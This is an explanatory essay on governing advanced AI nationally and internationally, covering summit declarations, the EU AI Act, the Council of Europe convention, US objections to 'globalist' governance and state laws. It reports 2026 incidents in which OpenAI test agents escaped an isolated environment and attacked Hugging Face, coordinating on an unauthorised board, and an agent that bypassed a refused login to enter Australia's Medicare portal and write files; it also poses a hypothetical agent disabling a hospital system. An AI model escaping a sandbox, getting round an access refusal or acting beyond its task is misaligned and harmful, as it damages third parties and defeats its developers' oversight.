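# National and international governance of advanced AI: sovereignty, race and arms control

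## What governing advanced AI means and who can take part

Governing advanced AI means deciding what developers of the most capable AI systems may do and who checks that they comply. Governments have so far relied mainly on their own laws and on statements they sign at summits, and they disagree about whether that is enough. Under a *national approach*, each state regulates AI under its own law and accepts no new international authority. Under a *multilateral approach*, several states, rivals included, accept common rules or institutions. Allied or like-minded states can also form a *coalition* and agree on rules without their rivals.

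### Frontier AI and the compute behind it

Most of the dispute concerns *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a definition at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, and a law about "frontier" models needs a way to measure which ones count.

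A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. In *training*, chips process trillions of fragments of text (tokens) and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training reward it for solving problems. *Running* the model means loading the finished weights onto chips and using it. Developers now often run models as *agents*, which can browse the web, write and execute code and log in to services with little human supervision.

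Both stages consume *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind a model. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and roughly four more to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and 20,000 of them would need about nine days. At $30,000 each, those 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, not counting the buildings, power supply and engineers. The largest developers train on a bigger scale than this.

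Few organisations can spend that much, and most of those that can are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) or Chinese (such as DeepSeek and Alibaba). Fortune (2026) reported that many who followed that February's AI summit in New Delhi hoped "middle powers" could keep the technology's benefits from concentrating in a handful of companies from those two countries. The concentration makes an agreement simpler in one respect, because the US and Chinese governments could together cover most frontier training. But they would also give up the most by accepting limits. Nearly every other state uses, and is exposed to, systems whose development it cannot influence through its own law.

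### Declarations, treaties and agencies

A *non-binding declaration* is a political statement. A government that signs one and does nothing breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. A *treaty* is a written agreement that creates duties under international law. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then each ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it.

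A treaty can take years to become binding after it is signed. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. As of September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of why the convention had stalled.

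Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now serves mostly as a signal. Signing still has some legal effect, since Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. Ratification has been delayed partly by ordinary parliamentary business and perhaps partly by caution about what follows entry into force, when a conference of the parties would begin to interpret the text and monitor how members apply it.

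That caution is about *delegated authority*, the power that states hand to an international body. An *international agency* is a standing body with its own staff and budget, usually created by treaty, and its influence depends on how much authority states delegate to it. An agency that only collects reports from its members has little authority, while one whose inspectors may enter a data centre, or whose board can overrule a member by majority vote, has a great deal. No worldwide agency has such powers over frontier AI.

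### Three questions that sort the arrangements

Governance arrangements differ in who takes part, how binding the rules are, and how much authority the members give up.

The number of states taking part in AI governance ranges from one to all of them. Australian criminal law on computer intrusion involves a single state. A coalition issued the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, and the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, but not China. VOA reported that two rivals, the United States and China, agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. Every member state of the United Nations can join its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) covers the dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026.

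The EU's AI Act ranks near the top on the other two scales. It is law in all 27 member states. Developers of general-purpose models must document technical details for regulators and publish summaries of their training data, and Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes fines based on a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover. The member states have also given real power to a common body, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees those developers. That office and the national authorities have begun to enforce the Act, as RTTNews reported in *New AI Act Rules Come Into Force In European Union* (2026).

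| Arrangement | Who takes part | How binding | Authority members give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian law on computer intrusion | One state | Binding | None |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Coalition: ten countries and the EU | Non-binding | None |
| EU AI Act | Coalition: the 27 EU members | Binding, with fines | High: a common office supervises developers |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories in June 2026 | Binding on those who ratify, once in force | Low: a conference that interprets and monitors |
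| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Non-binding | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries, rivals included, and two organisations | Non-binding | None |

A multilateral agreement need not be binding, as the last row shows, though people often use "multilateral" as if it meant "binding". The official text of the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the United States, China and Russia among 90 endorsing countries, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. (Press reports at the time gave slightly lower counts.) The initiatives in it are voluntary, and the signatories promised to respect national sovereignty. The United States could therefore endorse it without contradicting the head of its delegation, who had said a day earlier that Washington "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The signatories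 gave up no authority by endorsing the declaration.

The AI Act, by contrast, has strict rules and a strong common office, but neither the United States nor China is a member. Their companies still have to comply if they want to sell in the EU. The Council of Europe convention falls in between. The United States signed it, but the signature table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* has no entry for China.

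No row in the table combines rivals, binding rules and substantial delegated authority. Serious proposals for a treaty or an agency seek that combination, and serious objections are directed at it. Critics may be concerned with different scales. For example, someone who fears foreign inspectors has little reason to fear the New Delhi Declaration, and a critic who finds summits toothless is not necessarily asking for a world regulator.

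### Why the question crosses borders: the incidents of 2026

For years the case for international rules rested on harms that might happen. In 2026 AI agents began entering computer systems without permission, including some in a different country from the company running the agents.

The best-documented case came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got round those controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where AI researchers share models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200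 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own models were responsible and announced this the next day. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice for Australian businesses and government bodies about the test.

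By then Australia had already had its own incident, without its government knowing. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese report, describes what followed. When the portal refused it access, the agent found another way in, opened non-public files and wrote to files on the system. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing earlier evaluation work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the intrusion. The company reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, through a public mailbox for researchers who find security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in New York on 23 September.

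An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal seems to have done little damage. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the portal holds aggregate statistics and no individual medical histories, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. They also report that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their own agents accessed outside systems. How Australia found out matters more for governance. Its own systems missed the intrusion, it could not see OpenAI's testing, and it learned of the breach only when a foreign company told it.

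This is good evidence that tests in one country can cause problems in another, but weaker evidence that a treaty is needed. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing criminal laws against unauthorised intrusion. The Australian government has said it will examine whether OpenAI bears criminal liability. An American law requiring companies to notify foreign victims within days would also have shortened the wait, without a new international body.

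Such remedies depend heavily on goodwill, though. Australia and the United States are allies, and OpenAI is a company that courts can reach. Neither condition would hold for a developer in a hostile state, or for a model whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If that is right, a country's exposure will depend less and less on the two governments that host most frontier training.

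### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The main public forum for these questions has been a series of summits, each with a different host and a somewhat different purpose.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: the AI Safety Summit. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the host gave the aim as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The United States and China both joined the declaration, whose signatories warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature".
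- May 2024, Seoul: the AI Seoul Summit, with innovation and inclusion now beside safety in the title of the leaders' declaration. Ministers from a wider group, 27 countries and the EU, signed a separate statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
- February 2025, Paris: the AI Action Summit. Its statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covers civil uses only, as the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) makes plain. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories; the United States and the United Kingdom refused.
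- February 2026, New Delhi: the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration has seven themes, among them access to AI resources, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. The word "safety" does not occur in it.

The summits' purpose has changed, but less than one would expect from their names. At Bletchley, governments had already written about inclusion, development and the digital divide. The New Delhi text drops the Bletchley passage on frontier AI, which raised specific concerns about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. In its place is a short section on "secure and trusted AI" that recognises voluntary measures led by industry.

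Over the same period, the number of countries behind the main declaration rose from 28 to 90. Thinner content may explain some of the increase, but the United States and the United Kingdom signed the safety text at Bletchley and did not sign the milder one in Paris. The New Delhi declaration came four months before an agent entered the Medicare portal. The Swiss hosts of the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, have set two priorities, the second of which is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

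## The objection that international governance is a globalist project

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit and rejected global governance of AI both before and after it. Senior US officials argued against global governance at least five times between September 2025 and September 2026, including three times at the United Nations, and by the end of that period they were calling it "globalist".

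### What US officials have said

Kratsios set out the position to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical newsletter piece from Nonzero, quotes the written version of his remarks, in which he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In a United Nations transcript of the meeting, he places his trust in the freedom of citizens, the cooperation of statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He also warned that over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

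In New Delhi, Kratsios dropped the earlier reference to international bodies and rejected global governance of AI outright. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told other governments that looking after their own people did not require joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He offered them American technology instead, which they could own and run under their own laws.

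Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, took a milder position in June 2026. He described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. But he saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

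President Trump made this objection at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes the passage at length. Trump said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in" if necessary. He also announced that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence", so the term means AI in general in American statements since then. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also pledged to oppose global taxes and rejected the idea of a global government.

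Kratsios repeated the "globalist scheme" line to the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that he supported international dialogue but said a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. The Turkish outlet Anews quoted him as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

Americans have used "globalist" since the 1940s, at first for supporters of an active foreign policy and later as an insult on the nationalist right, where it has sometimes been a coded term for Jews. Trump rejected "globalism" in favour of national sovereignty at the UN in 2018 (Protothema, *Donald Trump*, 2018). In 2025 he applied the word to migration and climate policy (The Signal, *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals*, 2025).

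Critics who call international rules "globalist" are accusing supporters of putting something else above their own country. The case against the rules is stronger without that accusation.

### The argument step by step

Neither Trump nor Kratsios laid out a formal argument, but their speeches support this reconstruction:

1. Only institutions answerable to a people may bind it.
2. International bodies are not answerable to a people in this way.
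3. Dialogue between states drifts into authority over them.
4. Central control of AI slows adoption, protects established companies and can serve tyranny.
5. So each state should regulate AI for itself.

(Trump also tied his rejection to a race with China, which "whoever wins AI" will win outright. That is a separate argument with its own premises.)

### Who may bind a people

If Congress passes a licensing law for AI that turns out to block useful medical software, American voters can remove the legislators responsible, and the next Congress can repeal the law. If an international board had made the same rule, those voters could not remove its members. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because the technology changes so fast that many early rules will be mistaken, and the people they harm need a quick way to get rid of them. Kratsios adds that needs differ from place to place,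 so governance "must be local".

The obvious difficulty with this objection is that AI systems can harm people who have no vote over them. Nonzero complained in 2025 that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a weapon designed abroad with AI, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked at the Security Council for a global framework to limit the harm that a small number of states and firms could do with "such immense power" over everyone else. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in New Delhi against leaving AI's future to a handful of countries or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

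A defender of the premise can answer that suffering a harm is different from living under a foreign ruler, and that states have always dealt with cross-border harm through lawsuits, diplomacy and retaliation. This answer seems right for damage a court can compensate, but it is much less convincing for a pandemic, where any remedy would come after the deaths.

Another problem is that premise 1 allows more than its defenders usually admit. Under the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Voters can remove both the president and the senators, so a treaty ratified this way comes from answerable institutions. Someone who objects to it needs another reason, perhaps that it binds later voters. Ordinary laws and government debts also bind later voters, so that objection depends on how easily a later government can withdraw from the treaty.

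Premise 1 also fits the conclusion awkwardly. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Council in 2026, and he urged the other members to do the same for their own peoples. China is a permanent member, but Chinese voters cannot remove their government, so premise 1, read strictly, gives Beijing no right to regulate AI in China. A defender can appeal instead to the older principle that outsiders should leave each state alone however it governs itself, which is respectable but does not depend on whether a government answers to its people.

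### Whether international bodies can be answerable

Nobody elects the staff of the UN. A voter in Ohio helps choose a president, who chooses an ambassador, who has one voice among many, so the voter has almost no influence. International bodies can also be badly unrepresentative. After the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI, the Stimson Center observed that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

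Russia's delegate made a version of this complaint in that debate. He said that the Council over-represents Western states, and that rules dividing AI into good and bad uses raise the question of "who will decide". He would surely answer that the same small group of countries will. The US administration worries about a different group deciding, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

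But Russia drew the opposite conclusion from Washington's and, like China, wanted the UN as a whole, where every state has a seat, to coordinate AI policy. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the UN the "legitimate and inclusive forum" a day after Kratsios spoke. People who agree that a body is unrepresentative may therefore want to reform it or move its work elsewhere, so their agreement doesn't by itself favour national regulation.

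Supporters of international bodies point out that nobody elects central bankers or drug regulators either. Democracies accept such agencies because a legislature wrote their mandate and can rewrite it. I think the comparison is useful mainly for showing how international bodies differ. Congress can change an American agency's mandate on its own, but changing an international body's mandate requires the agreement of other governments, some of them rivals. If the United States cannot get that agreement, its only remaining recourse is to leave.

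### Whether talk turns into authority

The UN's statements are good evidence for the prediction that dialogue drifts toward governance, since officials who organise dialogues generally hope they will lead to further action. When the UN launched its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue in September 2025, it described them in a statement as "designed to bring effective global AI governance a step closer to reality". Klare (2025) wrote in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that the organisation was considering "possible curbs" on the technology's future use. A year later, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information on safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

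Climate policy is a precedent for international obligations that bind only the governments that accept them. In 1992 governments agreed on a framework convention that set no binding limits on emissions. Five years later they added the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for industrialised countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it never had to meet its target.

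European integration is a better example for the sceptics. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law overrides national law, although the member states had not written this into their treaty and no parliament had voted on it. However, the members had already delegated authority to the court, and its rulings, rather than talks alone, extended that authority. A government that fears a gradual loss of authority therefore has most reason to examine clauses that let a court, board or conference interpret an agreement.

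So far, international AI governance does not appear to be drifting toward supranational control. The summit declarations became milder between Bletchley and New Delhi, and they delegated no authority to anyone.

### Slow adoption, incumbents and tyranny

Premise 4 contains three predictions. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he called a foundation for abundance that the world left unrealised for decades.

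Large AI companies may welcome licensing rules that keep smaller rivals out, because they can afford a licence much more easily. Kratsios put the planned 2026 infrastructure spending of the four largest American AI companies at nearly $700 billion, or about $175 billion each. If a licence cost $10 million, that would be less than a hundredth of one percent of one of those companies' infrastructure budgets, but a fifth of all the money held by a start-up with $50 million.

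In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the UN Security Council to support international cooperation and told it that no single actor should dominate AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described AI executives as pleading for controls. Sceptics could see the request as a sign that incumbents want protection, but it fits equally well with the theory that they know their systems best and are worried. On its own, the request is weak evidence for either theory.

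The cost to small companies depends on how a rule is written. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs would not affect most start-ups. The industry also became concentrated without any global regulator. The governments of several developing countries, including Panama and Sierra Leone, asked for international rules at the Council's 2025 debate, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. They may be wrong about their interests, but they did not see such rules as a way to shut them out.

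A bigger problem for premise 4 is that most of it also applies to national regulators. For example, national authorities license nuclear reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency does not. A national government can also use AI for tyranny, with or without a treaty.

Companies and dissidents can escape a national rule by moving abroad, but they can't escape a worldwide one. If one country bans a useful kind of AI, its neighbours can allow it, and everyone learns from the comparison. If a mistaken rule covers the whole world, no such comparison is possible. This seems to be the best reason to prefer many regulators to one, and it gets stronger as the rule gets broader. It is a much weaker objection to a narrow ban on something nobody should do, because there is little to learn from letting one country try.

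### Dialogue, treaty duties and delegated authority

Someone who rejects "global governance" could be rejecting non-binding dialogue, treaty duties that a state consents to, or delegated authority. The objection's premises do not apply equally to all three.

| Target | Example | Premises that apply | US practice on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | UN Global Dialogue | Only the prediction of drift | Accepts some of it, including with China |
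| Treaty duties accepted by consent | Council of Europe convention | Drift, if a body interprets the text; slow adoption, if the duties are heavy | Signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it |
| Delegated authority | An agency whose board can overrule a member | All four | Rejects it |

American practice suggests that the administration distinguishes between cooperating with other states and delegating authority to an international body. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and it agreed with China on an incident channel in the same week as Kratsios's second speech to the Security Council. The Action Plan supports like-minded nations working together on AI. In other fields, the United States even accepts delegated authority, as when it admits international inspectors to American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

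Three cases show where the objection has force.

Premises 1 and 2 hardly apply to a treaty with a withdrawal clause, because voters can change their country's obligations by changing its government. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 after an election, and left again in January 2026 after another. Leaving can be harder in practice than on paper, for instance if a country has already dismantled data centres or if other members threaten sanctions. An AI treaty that is easy to leave would also be less useful against a rival that might leave it.

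The objection is strongest against a body that decides by majority. If every UN member had one vote on a world AI board, the United States would have about 0.5 percent of the votes with about 4 percent of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would help the United States but would help China and India far more. Under either system, other governments could impose a rule that every elected American official had opposed. Supporters can reply that members agreed to the voting procedure when they joined, but such general consent is a weak justification for rules nobody could have foreseen. A veto would remove the problem for whoever held it, but the board could then do nothing when the major powers disagreed.

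The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal shows that sovereignty can be a reason for international governance. Australia had made intrusion a crime, but it had no say over how an American company tested its agents. Leaving each state to regulate for itself gave Australians no control over the decision that affected them.

Older doctrines of sovereignty give Australia some support. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty covers computer networks, and it would be hard to apply to the Medicare breach, because nothing suggests that Washington knew about it before OpenAI did. Requiring companies and governments to report such intrusions promptly would fill part of that gap. This would need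 no global regulator, and it seems compatible with Helberg's openness to coordination on cybersecurity.

Countries without frontier developers face this problem all the time. Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology, and conceded that complete self-sufficiency is "unrealistic for any country". A government that follows his advice can keep its data at home and decide how its citizens use an American model, but it cannot decide what the next model will be able to do or how the developer tests it.

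### The fear of a world state

Some opponents of AI governance fear that it could lead to a world government. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and the Washington Post and the Guardian reported on them from recordings. He suggested that a modern Antichrist would win power by promising to save people from catastrophes such as nuclear war, climate change and runaway AI, and would then stop scientific progress under a single world government.

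The objection doesn't depend on the theology. Fear of extinction can justify almost any power, because nearly any other harm looks small by comparison. If the danger is global, the power that guards against it has to be global too. A bad world government might then last indefinitely, because there would be no other states to defeat it or shelter its opponents.

Adam Thierer made a secular and more practical case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that worldwide bans or controls on powerful AI would require sweeping surveillance and coercion, and that some governments would evade them anyway. He opposed delegated international authority and preferred continued communication between countries, professional standards and other flexible measures.

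The UN replies that it does not seek to regulate AI, and the mandates of its new bodies support this so far. When the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, it asked the panel for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. Neither body can make rules. The General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and the United States can veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

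This is more reassuring about the present than about the future. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, did not recommend an international agency, but it said that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that global regulatory frameworks must ensure that AI systems comply with international law, and he called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Some people at the UN therefore do want binding international law on AI, though states would have to negotiate and adopt it themselves.

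A world state would need taxes, police and courts with power over individuals. An agreement to limit the largest training runs needs none of these, although checking compliance could become much more intrusive if dangerous models became cheap to train. Thiel's reasoning also has the weakness he sees in his opponents'. He asks people to give up protection against one catastrophe because that protection might lead to a worse one, but he offers no way to compare how likely the two are.

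Some who favour stronger international controls take the danger of tyranny seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that humanity might survive some technologies only with far more surveillance and global governance than exist today. He conceded that building the machinery for totalitarianism is a risk even if its builders never mean to use it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who signed a 2025 letter calling for international "red lines" on AI, told the Security Council that AI itself could enable a disproportionate concentration of economic, political or military power. That danger also exists under national regulation, because a single government or company could gain that power. In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio proposed spreading defensive AI research across a network of laboratories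 in several democracies, partly so that no single one could seize control.

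## National rules and coalitions of allies

A government that rejects a world regulator still has to decide what its own developers may do. The US federal government has so far relied mainly on developers' promises, while California and New York have passed laws. The European Union has a regulator that can impose fines, and in China a company generally has to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public.

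### Four kinds of domestic rule

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

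Under the Accord, the companies choose their own auditors. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

On 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has kept its word. The Accord carries no penalty for missing a date, but a company that does so faces embarrassment, and perhaps a deception claim if it has advertised its compliance.

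Federal review of models before release is also voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off signing an earlier version of the order establishing it because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. In August the White House would not publish the evaluation framework it had gone over with the companies, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

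State law goes further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. But the law's narrow definition mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe, so an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal might not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours.

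The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on models, and order developers to restrict or recall them. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. However, the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

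Most of the duties in China's main instrument, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, concern the content a service produces and the data behind it. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values". The Measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

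| Rules | What developers must do | Whom they reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Keep internal controls, hire an auditor, report to a board committee | The six companies that signed | None |
| California and New York laws | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York up to $3 million for repeat violations |
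| EU AI Act | Document models; for those with systemic risk, also test them, reduce the risks and report incidents | Any developer that puts a model on the EU market | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall |
| China's Interim Measures | Control content and, for services that can influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and register | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Warnings and suspension; foreign services can be blocked |

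For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU therefore has the toughest penalties, although it hosts very little frontier training. The US federal government could stop most frontier training but has asked companies for voluntary commitments.

### What national rules do well

Besides being answerable to voters, a legislature can often act faster than a treaty conference. California's law took effect about a year after the bill was introduced, while the Council of Europe's convention has been open for signature for more than two years and does not yet bind any party. National law can also be slow. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after the Commission's proposal.

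Legislatures can also correct their mistakes quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This flexibility therefore also lets an industry lobby against a rule that was working.

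Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued at a debate in Washington on 1 December that states should experiment with AI laws. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can build on, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to an industry count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, whose trade group made the count, said at the same debate that such laws can conflict. For example, some require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so.

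State experimentation works better for rules on the uses of AI than for rules on frontier models. States can try different rules on deepfakes and compare the results. But a developer usually trains one model for everyone, so the strictest state tends to set the safety practice for every state, leaving little to compare. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

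The Trump administration wants states to have much less power to regulate AI. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been more hesitant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. With Democrats about to control both chambers under a Republican president, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain.

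The last argument for national rules is that a large market can export them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". A company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which gives Europeans some influence over American developers without a treaty. This influence is limited for frontier AI because a developer can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, and a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory may never enter the market. Small countries have hardly any influence of this kind.

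### One model, three countries

Suppose a company trains a model in country A and rents a data centre in country B to run it. An agent built on the model then breaks into a hospital network in country C and disables the booking system, although nobody told it to.

Before release, only A has real control. It can require safety tests, send inspectors to the developer or forbid the training run. C can set conditions for selling the model to its residents, but those conditions matter only if the developer wants customers in C.

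Once the model is running, country B gains power over it because the data centre is there. B's authorities can order the data centre to cut off the developer and preserve the logs of what the agent did. Country A can still make the developer change or withdraw the model, wherever the computers are, because the developer is in A. Country C can block traffic from the data centre, though a capable agent may find another route.

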